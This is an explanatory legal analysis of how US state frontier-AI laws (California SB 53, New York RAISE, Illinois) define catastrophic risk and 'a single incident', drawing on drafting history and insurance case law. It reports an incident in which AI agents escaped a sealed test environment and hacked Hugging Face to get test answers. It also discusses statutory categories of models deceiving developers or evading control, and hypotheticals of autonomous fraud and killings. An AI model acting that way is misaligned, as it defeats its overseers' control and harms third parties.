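# Harm spread across many people and the single-incident catastrophe threshold in AI law

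## What do American AI safety laws count as a catastrophe?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. California passed the first, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since adopted much of its text. All three laws require the companies that train these models to assess and manage "catastrophic risk", publish how they do so, and report certain incidents to the state. Most of these duties cover only what the laws define as catastrophic risk.

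Suppose a million people use the same AI model for advice on their savings, and a fault in the model costs each of them $1,500. Together they lose $1.5 billion, which exceeds the $1 billion threshold California's lawmakers set for a catastrophe. But nobody goes bankrupt, the losses are spread over a year and across fifty states, and most of the people who lose money never suspect the model. Or suppose the advice is medical, and it raises each user's chance of dying that year by one in ten thousand. Among a million users, that comes to about a hundred extra deaths, roughly twice the number in the statute, and no doctor could tell which of the year's deaths the advice caused.

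This kind of harm is diffuse, meaning that it is large in total but spread over many people, places or months, with a small or unprovable share in each case. Neither example would count as a catastrophe under the state laws, because the totals are large enough but the harm doesn't meet the rest of the definition.

### Which models and which companies

The laws apply to frontier models. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A foundation model is trained on broad data and designed for general use, so that people can adapt it to many different tasks. In *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, the Illinois Senate Democrats give ChatGPT and Claude as examples of what the Illinois law is aimed at.

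Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. If the developer and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties. Companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers, as the law firm DWT points out in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). So a bank that rents a frontier model to screen loan applicants has no duties under these laws, no matter how many applicants it wrongly rejects.

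Fraud committed with a smaller, cheaper model doesn't count as a catastrophic risk, because the incident must involve a frontier model. In the act's opening findings, California's legislators acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose serious catastrophic risks too, but they left that problem to a future bill.

### Five tests in one sentence

California's definition is one long sentence in section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full act as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). CounselStack, a legal database, shows the same wording for the section as of May 2026.

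The definition opens with a "foreseeable and material risk", so developers apply it to a new model before anything has happened. It excludes trivial dangers and those that nobody could have foreseen. But the act does not define "foreseeable" or "material" or give a probability, so it is unclear whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is material. Large developers have to describe their own thresholds for judging when a model has dangerous capabilities, so the companies make the initial judgment. The risk can come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model, which includes a company's private use of a model it has not released and its storage of a model that thieves might steal.

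The developer's activity with the model must also "materially contribute" to the harm. It need not be the main cause, but courts have yet to decide how large a contribution is enough.

Harm can meet the threshold in two ways. The first is death or serious injury to more than 50 people. On the natural reading, deaths and injuries are counted together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would qualify. The second is more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The two measures do not combine, so an attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million worth of buildings would not qualify. Property can be "tangible or intangible", so the second test covers some losses beyond buildings and machinery. A job offer that never came, or a month of depression, is much harder to fit under either test.

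All of this harm must arise from "a single incident". The act does not define this term either, and it is hard to say whether a long campaign of small harms could ever count as one incident.

Lastly, the incident must involve a frontier model doing at least one of three listed things:

- giving expert-level help to someone who is making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
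- acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it (theft here includes theft by false pretense, which is to say getting property by lying);
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The second item doesn't cover a fraud in which a gang directs a model through each step, because the gang is supervising the model. Such a fraud would have to qualify some other way. The list reflects the concerns in the legislators' findings, which mention AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

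A risk counts as catastrophic only if it meets every one of these tests. In the original savings case, a fault in the model leads to bad advice, which is not theft, a cyberattack or an escape from control. The case therefore fails the conduct test, whether or not the losses form one incident. Suppose instead that the model acts on its own and tricks each of the million users into sending it $1,500, which would be theft by false pretense if a person did it. This version meets the tests for conduct and total loss, so the outcome depends on whether a million deceptions are a single incident. If the model instead breaks into one financial exchange on one night and steals $1,500 from each of its million customers, it meets every test, provided the developer could have foreseen this.

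The three versions have the same total loss, number of victims and loss per victim, and differ only in how the harm occurs.

The medical case fails for the same reason as the first version of the savings case. Careless health advice is neither murder nor assault, even if it causes a hundred deaths.

Short descriptions of the law tend to leave this out. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official staff analysis for legislators, first summarizes catastrophic risks as those that "would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage" and gives the full definition a page later. Someone who stopped at the summary would think that both of the million-person cases qualified.

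### What the definition leaves out

Three exclusions follow the definition. The first covers information that anyone could find publicly in much the same form. If a model repeats what is in a library book on toxicology, the risk from that information does not count. The public source must be one "other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot claim the exclusion on the grounds that a rival's chatbot gives the same information.

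The second exclusion, for lawful activity of the federal government, takes military and intelligence uses off the table as long as they are legal.

The third covers harm from a frontier model combined with other software, where the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". This looks redundant, since material contribution is already one of the tests. Presumably the drafters wanted to reassure developers whose models become components in other people's products.

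A fourth exclusion appears separately, in section 22757.16, which says that a fall in the value of equity is not damage to property. Without it, a drop in share prices could have turned almost any AI scandal into a billion-dollar event. If a hack cuts a company's market value by $20 billion, only what the hack destroys or steals counts. Falling share prices are a diffuse loss, divided among everyone who holds the stock, and the only diffuse loss the legislature addressed by name.

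### Critical safety incidents

The act has a second defined term, the critical safety incident, which is an event that a developer must report to the state. There are four kinds:

1. someone gets at a frontier model's weights without authority, or alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results (the weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds);
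2. a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
3. loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first and third kinds need only one death or one bodily injury, so the threshold of 50 does not apply, and the injury does not have to be serious. The second and fourth kinds refer to catastrophic risk, so its tests apply to them. A developer therefore has to report a loss of control of a frontier model that leads to one broken arm, but not bad advice from the same model that costs a million people $1,500 each.

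The first and third kinds do not cover financial loss at all. The act's separate chapter on whistleblowers repeats the list, but there the item on stolen weights also covers property damage. It is hard to tell whether this difference was intentional. The whistleblower chapter also applies to foundation models of any size, not just those above the computing threshold.

An incident in July 2026 tested the four categories. Agents built on two of OpenAI's models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a sealed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded that the state laws arguably gave OpenAI no duty to report it. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so the first three categories did not apply. It was doubtful that the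 fourth did, because it was unclear whether the agents had "deceived" OpenAI, and harder still to show that the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of mass death or billion-dollar loss. Arnold and Llerena object that a government would want such information before mass harm occurs, not after. The gap is wider for diffuse harm, which may not be reportable even after it has happened.

### What hangs on the definition

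Latham & Watkins's *Illinois joins growing state-level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes that state's duties as organized around catastrophic risk, and California's are too. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must cover, among other things, the company's use of outside evaluators, the security of its model weights and the risks from its internal use of its models. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

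When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. Smaller frontier developers publish only basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses and the languages it supports. Developers of both sizes must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Neither may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

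If mass fraud or harm to users' mental health falls outside the definition, a company does not have to assess it and can legally leave it out of its summaries. The company may still choose to write about these harms in the same documents.

The penalty for a violation depends on its severity and is at most $1 million. Only the Attorney General can sue for it, and only against large developers. The violations are failures to publish or send a required document, report an incident, tell the truth, or follow one's own framework, and they don't include causing a catastrophe. A company whose model contributed to 60 deaths would owe no penalty under this chapter if it had followed its framework and filed its report on time. The chapter also provides no compensation for victims or their families.

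Those families would have to rely on other law, which SB 53 leaves intact. The state can use other law too. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta alleges that the company misled the public about safety and that its conduct is a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers the community at large. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up the profits from its allegedly risky practices. A nuisance claim has no fixed minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage.

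### New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it. The revision of March 2026 brought it into line with California's law. Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026).

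California, Illinois and New York define catastrophic risk the same way, including the exclusions, but their laws differ in the provisions around that definition. The definition in the enacted Illinois text, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, differs from California's only in layout and numbering. For New York, the State Senate publishes the Assembly's version of the amending bill, A 9449. Governor Hochul signed the Senate's version, S 8828, and DWT's account of it matches A 9449 on the definition, the deadlines and the size of the penalties.

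| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended by S 8828 | SB 315 |
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 2025; amendments March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property, from a single incident with listed conduct | Same | Same |
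| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly outside audit | Not in SB 53 as passed | No | Yes, for large developers |
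| Who can sue for violations | Attorney General | Attorney General; no private suits | Attorney General; no private suits |

New York's text includes a clause, absent from the other two, that preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person, company or factor was responsible for the harm. A developer would probably make this argument first in a case of diffuse harm, because each loss has many possible causes.

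The states also differ in how easily the definition could change. In California, the Department of Technology must report to the legislature by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer," which determine who has to obey the law. The department doesn't have to review the definition of "catastrophic risk," so it could recommend a new computing threshold every year without addressing what counts as a catastrophe.

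The May 2026 wording of the definition predates two more recent developments in California. Kuang (2026) reported on September 18, in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, that the governor had told state agencies to draw up AI safety regulations. On November 18, the governor's office announced next steps toward mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

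The yearly reports in New York and Illinois, which begin in 2028 and 2029, can recommend changes to any part of the law. New York's new office can also make rules to carry out the act. DWT notes that California did not give its own agency this general power. The office could not lower the threshold, because it is set in the statute, but it might be able to explain how it interprets "a single incident."

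## How did the words "single incident" enter the laws?

In February 2024, Scott Wiener, the state senator who later wrote SB 53, introduced a stricter bill on frontier models, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047). As amended on April 8, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that could help someone do at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, "via a single incident or multiple related incidents", so damage from several related attacks could count together. When SB 53 became law in September 2025, it included only the "single incident" wording and applied it to every kind of catastrophe.

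### SB 1047 and its series of attacks

Under SB 1047, a developer would have needed the ability to shut its model down, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". In the version that the California Legislature passed in August 2024, critical harm meant any of four things, if a model "caused or materially enabled" them:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
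- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a human did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity".

The bill put no number on mass casualties.

Only the item on cyberattacks specified whether damage from separate incidents could be added together. In mid-June, the damage could come from one incident or several related ones, according to the staff analysis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). Over the summer, the drafters replaced this wording with "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks". This removed the words "single incident" from the definition, but the rule hardly changed. Suppose a model attacks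 twenty hospitals, one a week, and each attack costs $60 million. Each attack is far below the $500 million threshold, but SB 1047 would have counted the whole series, which costs $1.2 billion.

SB 1047's item on crimes did not limit the damage to a single incident or any other unit. The damage only had to result from the model "engaging in conduct", which could continue for a year. If a model acting on its own had tricked a million users out of $1,500 each, their losses would probably have counted together as $1.5 billion in damage.

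This item also covered many more crimes than SB 53 does, including any crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence (extreme carelessness). So one could argue that it included the case in which bad medical advice causes a hundred extra deaths, if the advice was so careless that a human adviser would have been guilty of manslaughter. SB 53's shorter list of crimes rules out that argument.

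The clause on harms of comparable severity was even vaguer. Because it referred to public safety and security, a court might have limited it to events resembling weapons attacks and hacking. But lawyers could have argued that it also covered harms the drafters had not thought of. SB 53 has no equivalent clause.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether an AI system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. If anything, that complaint points toward diffuse harms, such as wrongly refused loans or benefits, but the bill that followed moved away from them.

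### The drafts of SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on regulating frontier models, and Wiener based SB 53 on their June 2025 report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed the bill's July 8 draft. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk had the same structure as today's, but it set the threshold at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". The harm had to arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct".

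In ordinary use, a scheme is a plan that someone carries out through any number of acts, and a course of conduct is a series of acts with some continuity between them. The twenty hospital attacks and the million small frauds would each fit either description if the model was following one plan. The July draft therefore allowed the harm from many separate acts to be added together, as long as the acts were connected.

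The September 5 draft had only "a single incident", the wording that became law.

| Version | Deaths or injuries | Money | Kind of loss | Unit of counting | Causal wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 | "Mass casualties", for weapons only | At least $500 million | Damage | For cyberattacks, one incident or multiple related incidents; for crimes by a model, none | "Enable" |
| SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 | "Mass casualties", no number | At least $500 million | Damage | For cyberattacks, one attack or a series; for crimes by a model, none | "Caused or materially enabled" |
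| SB 53, July 8, 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Damage to "rights in money or property" | Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct | "Materially contribute" |
| SB 53, as enacted in September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Damage to, or loss of, property, except a fall in the value of equity | Single incident | "Materially contribute" |
| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Same as SB 53 as enacted | Same | Same | Same | Same |

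New York's RAISE Act had passed both houses of the state legislature by July 2025. The California committee's staff wrote at the time that the RAISE Act and SB 53 defined risks and incidents in similar ways, but they were looking at the draft of SB 53 that still had the scheme wording. SB 53 no longer had that wording by the time New York's legislators revised their act to match California's.

### Which changes narrowed the law

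The cut from 100 people to 50, which looks like a large expansion, came with the amendments that Wiener accepted in committee in July, well before the September draft. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* describes an intermediate version, with the threshold at 50 and the Attorney General still able to redefine which developers the law covered. The September draft removed that power.

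Lowering the threshold from 100 to 50 expands the law's coverage of sudden disasters. An attack that kills 60 people in one afternoon would have missed the July threshold but meets the enacted one. For diffuse harm, the removal of the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" matters far more. Suppose a model running on its own sets out to kill people by tampering with medical devices, and kills 120 patients in 120 hospitals over six months. Those deaths could have counted together as one scheme under the July draft, but under the enacted law they count together only if the whole campaign is a single incident. If each death is its own incident, lowering the threshold to 50 makes no difference.

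It is harder to tell whether the change in the kind of loss widened or narrowed the law. Adding "loss of" property made it plain that stolen property counts even if it is undamaged. The drafters dropped the explicit mention of money, but they also wrote that property may be "tangible or intangible", which probably covers bank balances. A worker cheated of future wages might have had a better argument under the earlier phrase "rights in money", though this is uncertain. The later exclusion for falls in the value of equity clearly narrowed the law.

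Several cuts to the listed conduct also removed kinds of diffuse harm. The July draft covered a model that could "assist in" a cyberattack, which included hackers using a model as a tool. For other crimes it required only "limited human intervention", so it might have covered a gang that set a model to work on a fraud and checked on it occasionally. The enacted test, no meaningful human oversight, is stricter and also applies to cyberattacks. The July list also included any serious or violent felony, but the enacted list does not.

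The money threshold doubled from SB 1047 to SB 53, which narrowed the law for every kind of financial harm. Only the change in causal wording may have made diffuse harm easier to cover, because a model can contribute to harm that it did not cause or enable.

### Who asked for the cut

The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups objected to the scheme wording. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted in its July analysis, they called the definition contradictory because it listed a single incident alongside a scheme or course of conduct, "vastly expanding the scope of the bill". They wanted companies' safety plans to focus on a few categories of risk. They suggested leaving out, among other things, blackmail, theft by deception, cyber threats, publicly available information and cases where the model's contribution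 was not material.

They got the exclusions for public information and immaterial contributions and the narrowing to a single incident, but extortion, theft by false pretense and cyberattacks stayed in.

The committee's staff disagreed with the coalition that the July draft was too broad. They wrote that its high threshold would capture "only the most dire situations", although that draft still included schemes and courses of conduct. They connected the definition to the expert group's advice that lawmakers should concentrate on risks beyond those of earlier technologies such as search engines. That advice is a reason to list dangerous capabilities, but it has no obvious bearing on whether twenty attacks should count as one incident, since a model that can run twenty attacks by itself is as new as a model that can run one.

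By September the bill was much weaker. Wiener had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It no longer required outside audits, the maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million, and the revenue threshold for the heavier duties had risen from $100 million to $500 million. Committee staff also listed the "narrowing and refining" of various definitions, citing for example the merger of "dangerous capability" into the definition of catastrophic risk. They did not mention or explain the deletion of "scheme, or course of conduct".

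The evidence that the business coalition brought about this change is circumstantial but fairly good. The coalition complained about those words in July, they were gone by September 5, and staff attributed the narrowing in general to the bill's opponents. In the passages of its September letter that staff reprinted, the coalition thanked Wiener for recent amendments and complained about trade secrets, whistleblowers and fines, but no longer about schemes.

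The bill's supporters may not have seen the cut as a loss. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, endorsed the September version and, in its letter of support, paraphrased catastrophic risks as those that could contribute to "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages". This wording suggests that, at least for deaths, the company had one event in mind.

### What a court could infer from the missing words

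A California judge deciding what "a single incident" means would begin with the ordinary meaning of the text. If the text was ambiguous, the judge could consider the bill's history, including its earlier drafts and the committee analyses. A lobbying letter is normally weak evidence of what legislators intended, but the coalition's letter appeared in the analysis available to committee members.

A developer's lawyer would then argue that the amendment narrowed the bill. In July the bill had three units of counting, and legislators enacted only one. If "a single incident" already covered a scheme made up of many acts, removing the other two units changed nothing, but legislators presumably meant the amendment to do something. On this argument, a shared plan is no longer enough to make the parts of a scheme count as a single incident.

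Courts do infer what legislators intended from the words they removed from a bill. In *Russello v. United States* (1983), the US Supreme Court considered whether a racketeer had to forfeit the insurance money from an arson ring, or only his stake in the criminal business. An earlier bill had limited forfeiture to stakes in a business, but Congress removed the limit before passing the law. The Court took the removal as a sign that Congress did not want the limit. The same reasoning applies to California's bill, although its legislators removed words that widened the bill rather than words that limited it.

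SB 1047 adds some support to the argument. Wiener and his colleagues had written "multiple related incidents" and "series of cyberattacks" into that bill a year earlier, so they knew how to include repeated events. This is weaker evidence than SB 53's own drafts, since SB 1047 was a separate bill and never became law.

The inference assumes that the drafters cut the words to change the law's reach, but they may have had other reasons. The coalition had called the definition contradictory as well as broad, and a drafter could have answered the complaint about contradiction by choosing the simplest of three overlapping terms. The drafters were also rewriting the rest of the sentence. In July it ended with "involving a dangerous capability", and by September the list of capabilities had moved into the sentence. Drafters who rework a long sentence sometimes drop words they think are redundant.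 The cut may also have been a small part of a bargain over audits and fines, and most of the legislators who voted for the result may never have noticed it.

The September analysis does not mention the change, but that does not settle which of these happened. The analysis reused older text, and one passage still described the property test as damage to "rights in money or property", although the bill no longer had those words. Whoever prepared it could easily have missed a cut of five words elsewhere in the definition. The Supreme Court has been wary of relying on unexplained changes like this. In *Mead Corp. v. Tilley*, a 1989 pension case, it declined to give decisive weight to the unexplained removal of one word from a bill before it became law.

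Even if legislators did mean to narrow the law, the deletion shows only that being a scheme is no longer enough, not that a scheme can never be a single incident. If a town bans "dogs, pets and livestock" from a park and later strikes out "pets", pet dogs are still banned. Similarly, a fraud that a model plans and carries out against a million people in one hour is a scheme, but it could also be a single incident. The deletion is therefore a strong reason not to add up twenty hospital attacks over twenty weeks just because they followed one plan, but a weak reason to exclude the one-hour fraud.

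The argument would be even weaker in New York and Illinois, because legislators there copied the finished phrase and may never have seen the California draft that included the other two units. A judge in either state could reasonably question whether California's deletion shows what the state's own legislators intended.

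## What makes many harms one incident?

None of the three state laws defines "incident". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines twelve terms for its rules on frontier models, including "deploy" and "property", but not "incident". The term is also missing from the sixteen definitions in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the fifteen in the Illinois General Assembly's bill text.

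No court has ruled on the phrase "a single incident" either. California's SB 53 has been in force only since January 2026, and the other two laws take effect in January 2027. A judge in either of two lawsuits from November 2026 might one day have to interpret SB 53, because both suits rely on California's unfair competition law, which covers business practices that break some other law. One is the state's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The other is the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), in which four advocacy groups are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX.

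State officials have not explained the phrase. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so Snow did not have to decide how many incidents there had been to reach that conclusion.

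For now, the companies interpret the phrase themselves when they decide which risks to assess. A company that reads it narrowly takes little legal risk, because the act excuses statements about catastrophic risk that are reasonable and made in good faith.

All three laws require the state to set up a form for reporting critical safety incidents that includes "the date" of the incident. This suggests that an incident is an event that can be dated, though a single date field is weak evidence. The same provisions require a faster warning if an incident "poses an imminent risk of death", so an incident can last long enough to still be under way when the developer discovers it.

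The phrase "a single incident" means that harm from several incidents can't be counted together. A law about harm from "an incident" might have allowed this, because all three states have general rules of interpretation under which a singular noun can include the plural.

### Does the requirement apply to deaths?

The definition gives the test for deaths and injuries first, then the test for property damage. The words "arising from a single incident" come directly after the property test, with no comma, so they might limit only the property damage. In that case, 51 deaths would count even if they came from separate incidents.

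Everyday sentences have the same problem. If a museum offers free entry to "teachers or students living in the city", it's unclear whether a teacher from out of town gets in free. Courts have two rules of thumb for such sentences. Under the last-antecedent rule, a qualifier applies only to the item just before it. Under the series-qualifier rule, it applies to every item in the list if the items are parallel and the qualifier fits them all.

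The US Supreme Court has used both. *Lockhart v. United States* (2016) concerned a ten-year minimum sentence for certain offenders with an earlier conviction for "aggravated sexual abuse, sexual abuse, or abusive sexual conduct involving a minor or ward". Lockhart's earlier victim was an adult. The Court held that "involving a minor or ward" qualified only the last item, so the ten-year minimum applied to Lockhart. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that anyone who hears about an actor, director or producer involved with a new Star Wars film understands that all three are involved with it.

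In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Court reached the opposite conclusion. The case concerned a law that defined automatic dialing equipment as able to store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator". The Court applied that phrase to storing as well as producing, partly because of the comma before it. California's definition has no comma in that position.

California courts follow similar rules. In *White v. County of Sacramento* (1982), the state's Supreme Court said that a comma before a qualifier is evidence that it applies to the whole list, and that a qualifier naturally applies to every item if it fits the first as well as the last. These rules conflict for SB 53. The lack of a comma favors applying the single-incident requirement only to property damage, but deaths can arise from a single incident just as easily, which favors applying it to both.

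The rest of the sentence resolves the conflict. After "incident", the qualifier continues "involving a frontier model doing any of the following" and then lists the conduct. If the qualifier applied only to property, neither the single-incident requirement nor the list of conduct would apply to deaths. The list would then matter only for billion-dollar property damage. That reading is implausible because the list consists largely of things that kill people, and includes biological weapons, murder and assault.

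The reading would also make the law much broader. Any foreseeable and material risk that a model would contribute to 51 deaths, in any way and over any period, would count as catastrophic. The hundred deaths from slightly bad medical advice would qualify, and the traffic deaths of people who ask a model for directions while driving might too. Developers would have to manage all these risks through frameworks that the act designed for dangerous capabilities. Hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, which the legislators discussed in their findings, would be only a small part of what the law covered.

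The grammar doesn't allow a reading that exempts the deaths from the single-incident requirement but keeps the list of conduct. "Involving a frontier model" describes the incident, so without the incident the list has nothing to attach to.

Specialists read "arising from a single incident" as applying to both the death and property tests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) paraphrases the definition with a comma before the phrase, so that it covers both. A California judge would very probably read it the same way. Diffuse deaths therefore face the same obstacle as diffuse losses, and whether either can meet the threshold depends on what counts as one incident.

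### How insurers count events

Insurance law has more court decisions on this question than any other area of law. A liability policy typically pays up to a fixed limit for each "occurrence" or "accident", and the policyholder pays a deductible on each one. A company with a thousand small claims therefore wants them counted as one occurrence, so that it pays only one deductible, while a company with a few huge claims may want several occurrences, so that the limit applies several times. Courts have had to count occurrences in cases about floods, asbestos, car crashes and fraud.

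Most American courts use a cause test, under which they count the causes of the harm rather than the victims. California's Court of Appeal said in *Safeco v. Fireman's Fund* (2007) that injuries from a common source or the same negligent act are one occurrence, even if they differ in severity or extend over time. There are several occurrences if something interrupts the cause or if there are several independent causes. California courts have even said that a long series of thefts might be one occurrence if a single scheme lay behind it.

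A cause test can be hard to apply because a court must choose which cause to count. The Illinois Supreme Court faced this problem in *Nicor v. Associated Electric* (2006). A gas company's workers had spilled mercury in customers' homes while removing old equipment, and the company argued that its removal program was the single cause of all the spills. The court applied a cause test but counted each spill separately, because each resulted from what a worker did in a particular house rather than from a fault in the program that affected every house.

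A few courts have used an effect test instead, counting each injured person or damaged property as its own occurrence. If a dam burst and flooded forty farms, they would count forty occurrences.

New York uses its own test, called the "unfortunate event" test. The court first identifies the event that did the harm. Then it asks whether the events were close in time and place, and whether they belonged to one unbroken chain of causes. In 1959 the state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, counted two accidents when a rainstorm brought down two walls about 50 minutes apart. In 1973 it counted one accident when a driver hit a car, bounced off and immediately hit another.

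*Appalachian Insurance v. General Electric* (2007) applied the test to harm spread across many people. General Electric had sold turbines with asbestos insulation, and thousands of people who had worked around them sued. The company had primary insurance for the first $5 million of each occurrence and other policies for anything above that. No individual claim was worth close to $5 million, so the upper policies would pay only if the claims counted together. General Electric argued that they did, because they all resulted from its failure to warn people about the asbestos.

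The Court of Appeals disagreed. The claimants had breathed in asbestos at different sites, in different years and for different lengths of time, and the judges treated each person's exposure as a separate occurrence. They accepted that a common cause is relevant once a court has identified the incidents, but warned against confusing an incident with its cause. The same court was just as strict in 2013, when it held that a Brooklyn priest's repeated abuse of a child over several years was not a single occurrence, even though it involved one abuser and one victim.

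In the World Trade Center insurance litigation, billions of dollars depended on the definition of "occurrence." The developer Larry Silverstein and other investors leased the complex in July 2001 and arranged about $3.5 billion of insurance per occurrence. On September 11, hijackers flew planes into the two towers about a quarter of an hour apart. The insurers owed at most $3.5 billion if the attacks were one occurrence and up to twice that if they were two.

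Some of the World Trade Center's insurers had accepted a form that treated losses from one cause, or from "one series of similar causes", as one occurrence. In 2003 the federal appeals court in New York held that the September 11 attacks were clearly one occurrence under this form. Other insurers' contracts did not define "occurrence". The court found the word ambiguous in those contracts, and in December 2004 a jury decided that nine of these insurers had to pay for two occurrences.

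SB 53 resembles the contracts that have no definition. Its July 2025 draft was closer to the form that refers to a series of similar causes, because it included the words "scheme, or course of conduct," which legislators later deleted.

Insurance cases are only a rough guide to a safety statute. The judges are interpreting contracts, usually resolve doubts in the customer's favor, and often work with a definition that includes "continuous or repeated exposure", which is broader than the ordinary idea of an incident. But the cases do suggest that the same words could mean different things in different states, because California and Illinois courts start from the cause and New York courts start from the event.

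### How federal courts count them

Two federal statutes on where people can bring lawsuits use wording closer to "a single incident". One of them, the Class Action Fairness Act of 2005, lets defendants move many large lawsuits from state to federal court, including "mass actions" by 100 or more plaintiffs. It makes an exception for cases in which all the claims arise from "an event or occurrence" in the state where the plaintiffs sued and the injuries occurred in that state or a neighboring one. Courts disagree about whether a process that lasts for years can be an event or occurrence.

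In *Abraham v. St. Croix Renaissance Group* (2013), more than 400 people in the US Virgin Islands sued the owner of a disused alumina refinery. They alleged that wind had been blowing red industrial waste and asbestos from the site onto their homes for years. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for that region, held that these years of alleged pollution could be one event or occurrence. It reasoned that an event can be a continuing set of circumstances, as long as nothing significant interrupts it. The Fifth Circuit took a similar view the next year.

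The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, read "event or occurrence" more narrowly in *Allen v. Boeing* (2015). More than a hundred property owners near a Boeing plant in Washington State alleged that the company had polluted their groundwater over several decades and that a contractor had then mishandled the cleanup. The court gave the phrase its ordinary meaning of a single happening and held that decades of pollution did not qualify. Three years earlier, in *Nevada v. Bank of America*, it had refused to treat an alleged fraud on thousands of mortgage borrowers as a single event.

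*Allen* would not bind a California state judge interpreting a California statute, but one might find it persuasive. The word "single" in the California statute makes the narrow reading easier to defend than it was in *Allen*, where Congress had written only "an event or occurrence".

The other federal statute, section 1369 of Title 28 of the US Code, counts deaths, as the AI laws do. It gives federal courts jurisdiction over some lawsuits that arise from "a single accident" in which at least 75 people died. A federal judge in Rhode Island applied it to the 2003 fire at the Station nightclub, which killed 100 people. Congress intended it for plane crashes and disasters like this fire, so it defined an accident as sudden and required the deaths to occur at a "discrete location".

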